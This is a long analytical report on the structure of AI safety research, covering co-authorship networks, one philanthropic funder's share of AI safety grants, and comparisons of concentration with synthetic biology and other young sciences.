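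The two percentages can't both be right if "above the 75th percentile" means a quarter of the authors. A quarter of 1,815 is about 454, and 60% of that is 272, but fewer than 182 authors have several affiliations. Most authors probably have only one paper in the corpus and therefore a betweenness of zero. If more than three quarters are tied at zero, the group above the 75th percentile includes only authors with a betweenness above zero. For both percentages to be right, that group can contain at most about 300 authors, or 17% of the total.

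This also makes the 60% less impressive. An author needs at least two papers to have different affiliations on different papers, and also to be a broker. Suppose 300 of the 1,815 authors have two or more papers, and 180 of those have several affiliations. Then 60% of possible brokers would have several affiliations, even if moving between institutions did not help anyone become a broker. The students say the result holds at every cutoff they tried, but this problem would affect every cutoff. They could test for it with a null model that shuffles affiliation histories among authors with the same number of papers.

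The students' explanation is still plausible. Someone who moves from Berkeley to Anthropic has colleagues in both places, and writing papers with both groups would link them. But prolific authors would have more co-authors and more chances to move even if changing jobs had no effect on their role in the network. The students also searched for prominent researchers, which probably makes those researchers look more central than they are.

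### Universities, labs and fellowships

The students also drew a network of institutions, in which the strength of a tie depends on how many authors each institution contributed. A paper with five authors from each of two institutions creates a tie of ln(1 + 5 × 5), or about 3.3, while a paper with nine authors from one institution and one from the other creates a tie of about 2.3. They ranked the institutions by eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with strong ties to other central institutions.

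Elite universities lead this ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have more papers in the corpus than any other institutions but rank much lower, which the students take as a sign that the labs are insular. A paper with thirty authors from one lab adds to that lab's output but creates no ties to other institutions. The choice of papers may exaggerate the labs' insularity, since a canon is likely to include their own landmark projects. The conference tracker suggests that at least Google DeepMind is less insular, since its staff often join papers that other people lead.

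Ties between institutions of the same type are only slightly more common than expected by chance. The students report an assortativity of 0.087, where 1 would mean institutions work only with their own type and 0 would mean type makes no difference. They think this supports the idea that collaboration across sectors keeps the field connected. The low figure fits less well with their description of dense clusters of similar institutions.

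One commenter suggested that fellowship programs might explain why universities look so central, because these programs borrow mentors from other institutions. For example, a Berkeley PhD student might spend a summer at MATS, write a paper with a mentor at DeepMind, and list only Berkeley as an affiliation. The network would then show a tie between Berkeley and DeepMind but omit MATS. If the student listed MATS on a second paper, they would also count as an author with several affiliations without having changed jobs.

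The students agreed that the universities' lead might be an artifact for this reason, and added that fellows may list their graduate programs. They plan to check how often this happens and to find a way to show how many authors with several affiliations are mentors or former fellows. Borrowed mentors explain the labs' low ranking less convincingly, because a lab researcher who mentors a fellow from a university gives the lab an extra outside tie.

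The students have not yet compared AI safety with another field, so it is unclear whether its dependence on people who move between sectors is unusual. Anna Thieser, one of the students, says they are considering a comparison with another area of computer science, a young technology with close ties to industry such as blockchain mechanism design, or research on making AI more capable. She thinks a comparison with capabilities research would be more interesting but less independent, presumably because many of the same people and companies work on both capabilities and safety.

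## The share held by one philanthropic funder

Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety ranges from 5% to 87%, depending on what is counted. About 5% of the safety papers at the main machine learning conferences acknowledge its funding. It receives 87% of the acknowledgments in those papers that go to any of three philanthropies. Its share of grant money was about 72% in 2025 and will probably be a little over half in 2026.

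| Total | Coefficient Giving | Everyone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 120 | About 2,300 | 5% |
| Those with a known link to a safety organization or funder | 120 | About 600 | 20% |
| Expected grants from 13 funders, 2026 | $1 billion | $1.85 billion | 54% |
| Grants from 8 funders, 2025 | $409 million | $566 million | 72% |
| Credits to three philanthropies in the conference papers | 120 | 138 | 87% |

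### Credits in published papers

In the conference tracker, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects. Eight credit the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

The 87% is the least useful of these figures because it leaves out every other funder. Adding five philanthropies with seven credits each would lower it to 69%, and adding government science agencies would probably lower it much further. The 20% is partly circular because thanking Coefficient Giving is one way for a paper to qualify for the group of 600. If 60 of the 120 papers that thank it had no other link to a safety organization, selecting papers by organization alone would leave about 540, and the share would fall to 11%.

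For the field as a whole, 5% is the right figure to start from, but it understates the funder's support. Much of its money reaches researchers through someone else:

- **General support.** Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. A salaried researcher there lists Redwood as an affiliation and has little reason to thank the donor behind the salary.
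- **Fellowships.** The funder has supported MATS, whose fellows may thank only MATS. If all 48 papers that the tracker assigns to MATS belonged in the count and none named the donor, the total would rise from 120 to 168, or 7%.
- **Regranting.** About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so some of that fund's ten credits are partly for the same money.
- **Joint programs.** The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million program on safe AI for 2023 and 2024, with $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. A professor with one of those grants might thank only the government.

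Scholarships and training courses are even harder to trace, because researchers rarely acknowledge the sponsor of a course they took years earlier. If Coefficient Giving had supported all 600 linked papers in some way, its share would be 26%.

Counting acknowledgments can also overstate a donor's importance. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited applications for support ranging from credits for running AI models to seed money for a new organization. A paper that used a few credits counts the same as one whose authors lived on the grant for two years. This is full counting applied to funders, and it has the same drawback as it does for labs.

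The tracker could also have missed some credits because Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers, 999 date from 2026, and many of their authors could have used the new name. Even those who submitted before the change could have done so, because conferences review papers anonymously and authors usually add acknowledgments after acceptance. The tracker's builders list the funder as Open Philanthropy and don't mention searching for the new name, though anyone could check their public code.

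Even if the search missed every credit under the funder's new name, the funder's overall share would rise only from 5% to 9%. This estimate assumes that all 120 credits came from the 1,329 papers up to 2025, a rate of 9%. At the same rate, the 954 papers from 2026 that the builders could search would add about 86 credits. The real effect is probably smaller, because some authors kept using the old name and a smaller proportion of the 2026 papers have any link to the safety organizations.

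### Shares of grant money

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a total for each of the main donors. These are the figures in its edition of November 1, 2026:

| Funder | Granted in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
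| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The HHI falls from 0.54 to 0.33, so the effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 3.0. Philanthropic money is more concentrated than either papers or citations among the eleven institutions that Strauss and colleagues studied, where the effective number of institutions by citations was 5.9.

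A summer 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* gives nearly the same shares, 72% in 2025 ($400 million of about $554 million) and 56% in 2026 ($1 billion of about $1.79 billion). It lists a single amount each for AISTOF and the Long-Term Future Fund that could belong to either year. The totals here include those amounts in both years, but leaving them out changes the shares by less than two percentage points. The 2026 shares agree partly by luck, because the estimate for Longview fell from $350 million to $200 million between editions while the estimate for SFF more than doubled and Astralis was added to the list.

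Coefficient Giving's 2025 share would change fairly little if money from two other funders were added. Astralis deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it perhaps in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, which is not in the table, gave $7 million that year. Adding both amounts in full would lower the share to 68%.

The $409 million may also be too high. It combines $324 million from the funder's Navigating Transformative AI Fund with $85 million from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risk, and some of the $85 million may not have been for AI. Without that $85 million, the share would be 67%. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave the 2025 total for technical AI safety, security and field-building as $351 million, which would make the share 69%. Even with the lowest figure for Coefficient Giving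 and the two additions for other donors, the share is about 63%.

The 2026 share is much less certain because it depends on forecasts. The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an estimate based on a statement that the foundation was finalizing at least $130 million in grants. By November 1 it had not published a list of those grants. If the foundation gives nothing to AI safety this year, Coefficient Giving's share will be 62%. If Longview gives the $350 million in the earlier estimate, Coefficient Giving's share will be 50%.

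Coefficient Giving's own $1 billion is better supported. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) gave that figure for the money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than that, but some of these commitments cover several years. Its public list had only about $287 million for 2026 by the autumn, less than the $352 million the funder committed in August alone. The list didn't include the funder's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Using the public list with the forecasts for everyone else would put Coefficient Giving's 2026 share at only 25%.

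Some dollars appear in the table twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot, a training organization, a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. AISTOF gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, nearly a third of Manifund's total. Removing these duplicates would raise Coefficient Giving's share by less than a percentage point, because most of them are in the smaller rows.

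Some of Moskovitz's money goes through funds other than Coefficient Giving. He is providing $29 million of SFF's main round in 2026, while Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, is providing $34 million. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which several donors use a shared panel of evaluators. Moving Moskovitz's two contributions to Coefficient Giving's row would bring its share to 56%. Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other donors, so its judgment affects more money than its row shows.

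### Spending outside the donors' totals

All these percentages are shares of philanthropy, so they leave out spending by the frontier labs, governments and universities.

McAleese (2023), in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, roughly estimated the companies' contribution by multiplying the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary and doubling the result to cover other costs. His estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller AI company Conjecture was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low, because the big companies spend more on computing than the nonprofits he used to estimate costs.

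The labs have grown a great deal since then. If they had 300 safety researchers in total in 2025, which is only a guess, and each cost $600,000, as McAleese assumed for OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs would have spent $180 million. That would lower Coefficient Giving's 2025 share from 72% to 55%.

Counting public money would lower Coefficient Giving's share further. A compilation of AI safety funding from 2005 to mid-2026 lists about $340 million from governments, including $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute and its predecessor and $74 million for a program at ARIA, a British research agency. Most of the money dates from 2023 to 2025. If all of it were spread evenly over those three years, it would add a little over $110 million a year and lower the share to about 48%.

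The same compilation lists only $177 million in grants from Coefficient Giving over the funder's entire history, about a third of what the funder committed in 2024 and 2025 alone. The compilation has still been cited as evidence that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

University funding is the hardest to estimate. McAleese considered figures from $220,000 to $64 million a year and settled on about $1 million, plus $10 million in 2023 for the National Science Foundation program. The $1 million now looks far too low. The tracker lists 804 papers from 2026 with no known link to the safety organizations, and universities and public agencies probably paid for many of them. Even at $50,000 each, a figure made up for illustration, the 804 papers would have cost about $40 million.

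The donors' totals also include non-research spending, such as courses, events, policy work and career advice. In the compilation, 43% of grant money went to field-building. A donor could therefore supply most of the philanthropic money in AI safety but a much smaller share of the money for research.

Manifund's Trace database, which covers about $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders, could help to separate the two. However, AI assigned most of the tags describing each grant's purpose, and the totals for donors that don't report their grants are guesses. For example, individual grants account for only 9% of AISTOF's estimated $47 million.

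### Earlier estimates and the figure of 60%

The common claim that Coefficient Giving provides about 60% of AI safety funding seems to have no primary source. An online wiki lists $63.6 million for the funder in 2024 and cites McAleese's overview, which he updated with that year's data. That would be 60% of about $106 million, but nobody appears to have published a calculation using that total. The wiki also labels the $63.6 million "total funding raised", although McAleese was counting grants the funder made.

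McAleese's figures for 2023 do give a share close to 60% if only three funders are counted. He lists $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes Open Philanthropy's share 57%. Adding his estimates for companies, universities and smaller donors raises the total to about $145 million and lowers the share to 32%. He also mentions £100 million (about $125 million) that the British government announced for a new AI taskforce. If the government had spent it all in 2023, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 17%.

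The wiki's 2024 figure is also out of date. Coefficient Giving now puts its commitments that year at $168 million, more than two and a half times as much. SFF gave $41 million, Longview less than $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million or $6 million. On these figures, Coefficient Giving accounted for about 69% of the four funders' total, though including donors with no 2024 figures would lower its share.

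The funder's own comparison with climate philanthropy suggests a much lower share. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) put philanthropy for reducing climate risk at $9 billion to $15 billion, about 20 times the 2024 total for AI safety and security. That implies a total of $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, and the funder's $168 million would be 22% to 37% of it. The total may include small donors missing from other lists, or work not counted in the $168 million. The funder rounded the ratio heavily, so this estimate is weaker evidence than the sum of donors' figures.

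After recommending grants for SFF in 2024, one adviser estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, and that organizations it supported often got 80% of their money from it. The 80% describes a typical grantee, so it can't be used as Good Ventures' share of the whole field, which includes organizations it doesn't fund. For example, if Good Ventures gave $50 million of a $100 million total, and that made up 80% of each grantee's money, its grantees would have $62.5 million between them. The other $37.5 million would go to organizations with no money from Good Ventures.

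### Whether one donor narrows research

The argument that a dominant donor narrows research has four premises:

1. Many safety researchers depend on philanthropy.
2. One donor provides most of it.
3. That donor's choices reflect its own views and limits, as well as the quality of the work.
4. Researchers adapt to those choices, and other donors don't fill the gaps.

If all four are true, the field will probably explore fewer ideas than it would if the same amount of money came from several donors.

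Independent researchers and nonprofits depend heavily on philanthropy, while lab employees depend on it little. Most conference research has no known link to these donors and could probably continue if Coefficient Giving stopped giving. Policy groups and small nonprofits have fewer other sources of funding. The argument therefore applies to part of the field, but that part includes subjects, such as AI control, that the conferences hardly cover.

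The claim that one donor, Good Ventures, dominates AI safety funding is well supported, at least for 2025. Good Ventures can be dominant without funding every organization, since one that gets 80% of its budget from a single source can't easily do without that money.

The donor's views clearly affect what gets funded. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million in five months on research areas it had chosen with its technical advisers. Muehlhauser describes a shift since then toward finding a gap, designing a project to fill it and recruiting a founder. This gives the funder more say over topics than waiting for applications does. Coefficient Giving also mentions conservative policy groups that might do useful work but don't suit Good Ventures. It admits it was slow to recognize the growing value of technical safety research.

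One defense of this concentration is that a large organization contains many points of view. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and the organization's teams plan for different possible speeds of AI progress. A weaker defense is that every donor has preferences. SFF, for example, withdrew a recommended grant in October 2026 because of the recipient's public statements. But SFF expects to provide only about 3% of the year's grants, so losing its support hurts a researcher's chances less than losing Coefficient Giving's would.

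The most disputed premise is that other donors can fill the gaps. The SFF adviser guessed that groups in the categories Good Ventures avoided could reach only about a quarter of philanthropic money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. SFF responded by giving more than $19 million in that round, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, but this still didn't cover all the projects its advisers liked.

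Small donors sometimes fund work before the large one does. *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post from Manifund, gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that began in 2023 with $143,000 from four of Manifund's independent grantmakers. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organization that received Coefficient Giving's $160 million. Manifund chose this example to show that its program works, so we can't tell from it how many similar groups never found a second donor. The example also suggests that a project first funded by others may still need Coefficient Giving to grow.

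Coefficient Giving's post *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* instead attributes the gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications to any funder. This may be right, but people are less likely to propose a project if they expect the main donor to reject it, so a lack of applications could also reflect the donor's influence.

A staff shortage at Coefficient Giving can hold back much of the field when most of the money goes through it, even if its taste in research is broad. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who has sometimes recommended grants for SFF, named five organizations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that good organizations can have funding gaps because they want other donors, because the extra work falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because its staff have no time to investigate. The bulletin estimates that about 75 people there work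 on AI safety, or roughly one for every $13 million expected this year. Coefficient Giving has tried to speed up, and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

There is little direct evidence that the field's research is narrower as a result. Interpretability is the largest topic in the conference tracker, yet the compilation of grants lists only about $1 million specifically for it, not counting general grants to organizations that study it. Labs and universities probably did more than philanthropists to make it popular. A good test would be to compare the range of topics in the 120 papers that credit Open Philanthropy with the range in an equal number of other safety papers from the same years. The tracker has the data for this, but nobody seems to have published the result.

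Dependence on one donor is risky even if it doesn't narrow research. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many organizations had to return money they had received after early August. Good Ventures is far more stable, but it chose to stop funding several areas.

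### The funder's call for more donors

Coefficient Giving agrees that its role is too large. It says that it and Good Ventures have "a concentrated share" of the money and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It also says it can usually point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This is its own estimate, and donors who follow its advice add independent money but little independent judgment. But Coefficient Giving also welcomes advisers who make their own choices, including AISTOF and Longview.

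Many of its main grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. If an organization accepts at most a fraction c of its budget from one donor, each dollar from other donors lets that donor give up to c ÷ (1 − c) dollars. Each outside dollar therefore lets Good Ventures give up to one dollar if the limit is one half, or 67 cents if the limit is 40%.

Grantees cannot all get half or less of their funding from one donor if that donor provides most of the money. With Coefficient Giving's 2025 share at 72%, organizations that meet this limit could receive at most 56% of all grant money, and only if Coefficient Giving were the sole funder of all the others. At its expected 2026 share of 54%, the maximum would be 92%. A fairly small fall in the donor's share can therefore make diversification much easier.

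Coefficient Giving's share may fall further. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduces a public database of projects seeking money, predicts billions of dollars in new funding, some of it from employees of AI labs. If new donors added $1 billion a year to the 2026 total, its share would be 35%.

More donors don't always mean more independent decisions. The *AI safety funder bulletin* shows a lot of overlap among existing funders. Tallinn supports both SFF and Lightcone Commons, the head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of AISTOF is on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' safety program. The effective number of funders, 3.0, counts all of these separately.

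New money from the labs and their employees would also make more of the field dependent on wealth tied to the companies it studies. The OpenAI Foundation is already likely to be the second-largest donor in 2026. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures also invest in AI companies, but by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial stake in the policies their grantees work on.

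## Concentration of papers and citations in other young sciences

Nobody appears to have compared the concentration of AI safety research with that of another field matched for age and size. The closest comparison is a set of ETO counts, in which AI safety, broadly defined, appears much more American than AI research as a whole but no more dependent on a single organization. Synthetic biology, the young science with the most detailed record, seems to have depended on about thirty people when it was a little older than AI safety is now.

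### What makes a comparison fair

*Coauthorship and Citation Networks for Statisticians* reports a Gini coefficient for papers per author of 0.51 in statistics and 0.70 in physics. Statisticians seem to share their output more evenly, but physicists had far longer to build up large totals. The paper notes that the physics data span more than 100 years, while the statistics data come from four journals over ten years.

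A fair comparison needs two fields of the same age and size, measured with the same database and counting rule. Comparisons of citations also need the same citation window, the time each paper has had to collect citations. A paper from 2020 has had six years, while a paper from 2025 has had only one. In a field that grew mostly in the past two years, the few older papers will therefore seem to dominate the citation counts.

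The small number of papers is probably the biggest problem in measuring concentration in AI safety. The conference tracker lists only nine safety papers from 2019. At most nine organizations can have led them, so the top ten must account for 100% of the papers, even if the field was not concentrated.

The HHI is also too high in small samples, and a simple formula gives the size of the error. The HHI is the probability that two papers drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, come from the same organization. With N papers, there is a one-in-N chance of drawing the same paper twice, which always counts as a match. Otherwise the chance of a match is H, the HHI of the wider field that the papers came from. The average HHI for a sample of N papers is therefore

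1/N + (1 − 1/N) × H

Suppose 100 organizations are all equally likely to lead a safety paper, so that H is 0.01. The tracker's nine papers from 2019 would have an HHI of about 0.12 and an effective number of 8. Its 999 papers from 2026 would have an HHI of about 0.011 and an effective number of 91. The field would seem much less concentrated in 2026 only because it had published more papers.

The Gini coefficient usually errs in the opposite direction, understating concentration in small collections. If each of the nine papers came from a different organization, the Gini among those nine would be 0, the value for perfect equality, even though the top share could look high. In larger collections, the biggest institutions can have many more papers than those with just one. *Trends in the production of scientific data analysis resources* reports a Gini of 0.91 for all institutions in MEDLINE,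 a huge biomedical database, and 0.62 for those that published online tools for analyzing data. The difference in collection size probably explains part of that gap.

### Drawing equal-sized samples

Researchers usually correct for differences in field size by subsampling. To compare a field of 1,000 papers with one of 20,000, they draw 1,000 papers at random from the larger field, calculate the sample's HHI, and repeat this many times to get a range. If the smaller field's HHI is well outside that range, the difference isn't due to sample size alone.

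Citations need a second round of sampling, because the result depends on the number of citations as well as the number of papers. Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, using simulated papers in four tiers. A paper in the top 1% was four times as likely to attract each citation as one in the next 9%. The same ratio applied between each lower tier and the one below it, so a paper in the top 1% was 64 times as likely to attract each citation as one in the bottom 70%. They kept these odds fixed and set the numbers of papers and citations to the real totals for each year from 1996 to 2014. The Gini coefficient still fell as the totals rose.

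To correct for this, they choose a base year and then do the following for each later year:

1. Draw as many papers as the base year had.
2. From the citations to those papers, draw as many as the base year's papers received.
3. Calculate the Gini, HHI or other measure.
4. Repeat the draws and average the results.

The correction removed all of the false decline in the invented papers. In the real data, it removed most of the decline in health, the social sciences, the humanities, and mathematics and computer science, although some of the fall in health before 2005 appears to be genuine. It also removed most of the differences between fields, excluding the humanities, which Kim and colleagues left out because the field had too few citations to compare.

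The correction had less effect on measures of the most-cited papers. The proportion of papers that accounted for 20% of citations barely changed, except in the humanities. This favors top shares of citations over a Gini coefficient for a field growing as fast as AI safety, as long as the corpus is not tiny.

Subsampling can also mislead, because a large field usually contains many specialties. Suppose a field consists of ten specialties like AI safety, each with its own organizations and a leading organization that produces 5% of the specialty's papers. Each leader has only 0.5% of the whole field's papers, and drawing a tenth of those papers at random leaves that share at about 0.5%. AI safety would look ten times as dependent on its leader as the larger field, although every specialty in that field is just as concentrated. A better baseline is a single specialty at a similar stage, using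 subsampling only to remove the remaining difference in size.

Random sampling also leaves authors' records incomplete. Someone with five papers in the full field will usually have one or none in a random tenth of it, and most of their co-authorship ties will be missing. Comparing author totals and networks therefore requires complete data from a time when the other field was about as large as AI safety research.

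### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to the design of genes, cells and organisms. It began growing quickly in the early 2000s, and by 2015 it had about as many papers as some AI safety corpora have now. Raimbault, Cointet and Joly searched Web of Science for 12 phrases in July 2015 and found 4,605 publications by 11,348 authors (*Mapping the Emergence of Synthetic Biology*, 2016). For comparison, Roytburg and Miller's AI safety and ethics corpus has 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

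Eight of the ten institutions that appeared most often were American universities. Raimbault and colleagues also identified a core of 30 scientists, about 0.3% of the total, who co-authored 77 of the 100 articles that the field's papers cited most.

Two features of the method inflate this figure. Raimbault and colleagues chose the 30 by multiplying each author's betweenness by the citations to their work, so people with highly cited papers were likely to be included. They also used a form of full counting, in which an article belongs to the core set if any of the 30 is among its authors. Even so, the figure could not have been as high as 77 if the field's most cited work came from hundreds of unconnected people.

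The count of 77 articles is similar to a measure that AI safety still lacks, the share of references in a field's own papers that go to a particular group. Only 48 of the 100 most cited works were in the corpus. If both counts refer to the same list, the core set wrote at least 29 highly cited articles that the keyword search missed.

Twenty-five of the 30 worked at American institutions, although only 44% of the papers had an American author. Nearly all had ties to business. Of the 29 whose biographies Raimbault and colleagues could study, 27 had applied for patents, 20 sat on a company's scientific advisory board and 17 had founded a startup. In AI safety, too, the people who link universities and companies seem unusually central. But the synthetic biologists mostly kept their university posts, while many of the AI researchers moved to AI labs.

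Many new people entered synthetic biology while this core was in place. In 2014, 70% of the 3,044 authors had never published in the field before, down from 89% in 2004. A field with a high proportion of newcomers can therefore still have a small, influential center. The same could be true of AI safety, where most of the recent growth comes from outside the known safety organizations.

The definition of the field matters as much here as in AI safety. Shapira, Kwon and Youtie (2017), in *Tracking the emergence of synthetic biology*, ran four published search strategies on the same database for 2000–2015. The narrowest found 2,384 articles. The broadest, from Hu and Rousseau (2014) in *Synthetic biology*, included established subjects such as protein engineering and found 18,174. Hu and Rousseau put North America's share at 37%, while Raimbault and colleagues put the United States alone at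 45.6%. Part of that gap comes from full counting, which makes Raimbault and colleagues' shares for the United States, Europe and Asia add up to about 105%. Scaling them to 100% would still leave the United States with about 43%.

Shapira and colleagues' search found 8,064 publications from 3,700 organizations. An earlier, narrower search in Oldham and colleagues' *Synthetic Biology* had found 1,255 records from 682 organizations. The average number of publications per organization rose only from 1.8 to 2.2, so new organizations accounted for much of the growth. These averages don't show what share the leading organizations held, and neither study seems to have calculated a Gini coefficient or an HHI for organizations.

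### How collaboration networks form

Early in its life, a field usually consists of separate teams that rarely write papers together. Later, most of its authors belong to one connected group. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, followed this change in nine fields, some of them over several decades. They found that the number of co-authorship ties, E, grows with the number of authors, N, according to

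E = c × N^α

where c is a constant for each field. If α is 1, the ties grow in step with the authors, and the average author has the same number of co-authors as before. If α is above 1, the average rises and the network thickens.

| Field | Period | Authors by the end | Authors when the main group formed | α | Ties after a tenfold rise in authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 1990–2010 | 333,990 | 1,460 | 1.36 | 23 times as many |
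| Sustainability science | 1974–2009 | 36,984 | 6,285 | 1.27 | 19 times as many |
| Quantum computing | 1967–2005 | 7,518 | 171 | 1.22 | 17 times as many |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1992–2011 | 4,190 | 157 | 1.17 | 15 times as many |

All nine fields had an α above 1. In earlier work, Bettencourt and Kaiser found only one exception, cold fusion, where α was about 1. *Scale-free identity* (2024) notes that cold fusion was also the only field in that work that mainstream scientists considered "pathological".

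Across the nine fields, the number of authors at which the main group forms ranges from 18 for H5N1 influenza (bird flu) to more than 6,000 for sustainability science. Two fields with the same number of authors can therefore be at very different stages, so comparisons of their brokers should match fields by stage as well as size.

Bettencourt and Kaiser's results suggest that when a field first becomes connected, its network is a string of tightly knit teams, each weakly linked to the next. The few people who link neighboring teams then lie on almost every chain between distant authors. Their importance should decline as more links form and create other routes, although Bettencourt and Kaiser did not measure betweenness. Heavy dependence on a few brokers may therefore be a normal phase for a young field, and we can't tell from the figures for AI safety whether its dependence is greater than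 usual.

Raimbault and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison of networks. They plotted the share of authors in the largest connected group against the total number of authors for synthetic biology, zebrafish research and research on BRCA, a pair of genes linked to breast cancer. At the same number of authors, the largest group in synthetic biology included a smaller share of authors than in either of the other fields. That share was rising quickly and had reached 51% by 2015, compared with about 80% in other life sciences. Raimbault and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of approaches within synthetic biology, which produced many small groups that didn't work together.

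In the Columbia students' network of AI safety authors, the figure is over 95%. But the students picked 200 prominent papers by hand, many of which probably have long author lists and overlapping teams, while Raimbault and colleagues included everything their search found. A broader collection of AI safety papers would almost certainly contain more isolated groups.

### Yardsticks from science generally

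*Which Scientific Elite?* (Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues, 2009) started from a list of all 13,479 professors and university researchers in Quebec rather than a list of papers. It added up each person's papers and citations from 2000 to 2007 and research funding from 1999 to 2006. Citations were the most concentrated, followed by funding, papers and the number of funded projects.

In the natural sciences, engineering and health, 15% to 20% of all researchers had 80% of the citations. Leaving out those who had published nothing raised this to between 22% and 25%. Excluding them made a far bigger difference in education research, where 80% of the papers came from 9.2% of all researchers, or 54% of those who had published anything. Every AI safety corpus consists of papers, so it leaves out anyone who tried to do safety research and published nothing. It can be compared fairly only with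 the figures for researchers with at least one paper.

Researchers who led on one measure often did not lead on another. About 20% were in the top tenth of their field for at least one of papers, citations, funded projects and total funding, but only 3.2% were in the top tenth for all four. That share would have been 10% if the four rankings had agreed perfectly and 0.01% if they had been unrelated. A list of the most productive AI safety authors would therefore probably miss many of the most cited or best-funded ones.

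To count authors accurately, Larivière and colleagues had to check 125,656 articles by hand. They had found these articles by matching surnames and initials, and they removed the 51% that belonged to someone else with the same name. AI research has many authors with common names, so an automatic count could easily merge several of them into one very prolific person.

*Global citation inequality is on the rise*, by Nielsen and Andersen (2021), is the largest study of concentration among individual scientists. It covers about 26 million articles and 4 million authors in 118 disciplines, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. The most cited 1% of scientists increased their share of citations from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015. To account for growth in the number of researchers, Nielsen and Andersen resampled each year's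 data 1,000 times to match the number in 2000. Computer science seems to be an exception, as their table of fields shows a fall of about 7%. But that row covers only about 15,000 papers, presumably because the study relied on journals and computer scientists publish heavily at conferences.

Citations are just as unevenly distributed within individual universities. Using Google Scholar data, *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) found that at leading universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, about 10% of scientists account for about 65% of citations, while the less cited half account for 3%. *Biblioranking fundamental physics* (2018) found that 4% of papers in that field receive half of all citations. Even if a handful of papers had half of AI safety's citations, that alone would not make the field unusual.

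Whether growth makes citations more concentrated is less clear. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found more concentration in larger fields. Their main example is electrical and electronic engineering:

| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
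|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

Chu and Evans argue that researchers who face a flood of new papers rely on the famous ones. The ranking of a field's 50 most cited papers also becomes more stable as the field grows. Its year-to-year correlation is about 0.25 when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. In their supplement, they separate the effects of size and age and find that a tenfold increase in annual papers raises this correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging does.

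This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that growth lowers the Gini. The difference is probably that Kim and colleagues included uncited papers. Chu and Evans's figures must cover only papers cited at least once that year, because the bottom half could not have 43.7% of the citations if many of those papers had none. Kozlowski and colleagues also found that the trend reversed when they left out uncited articles.

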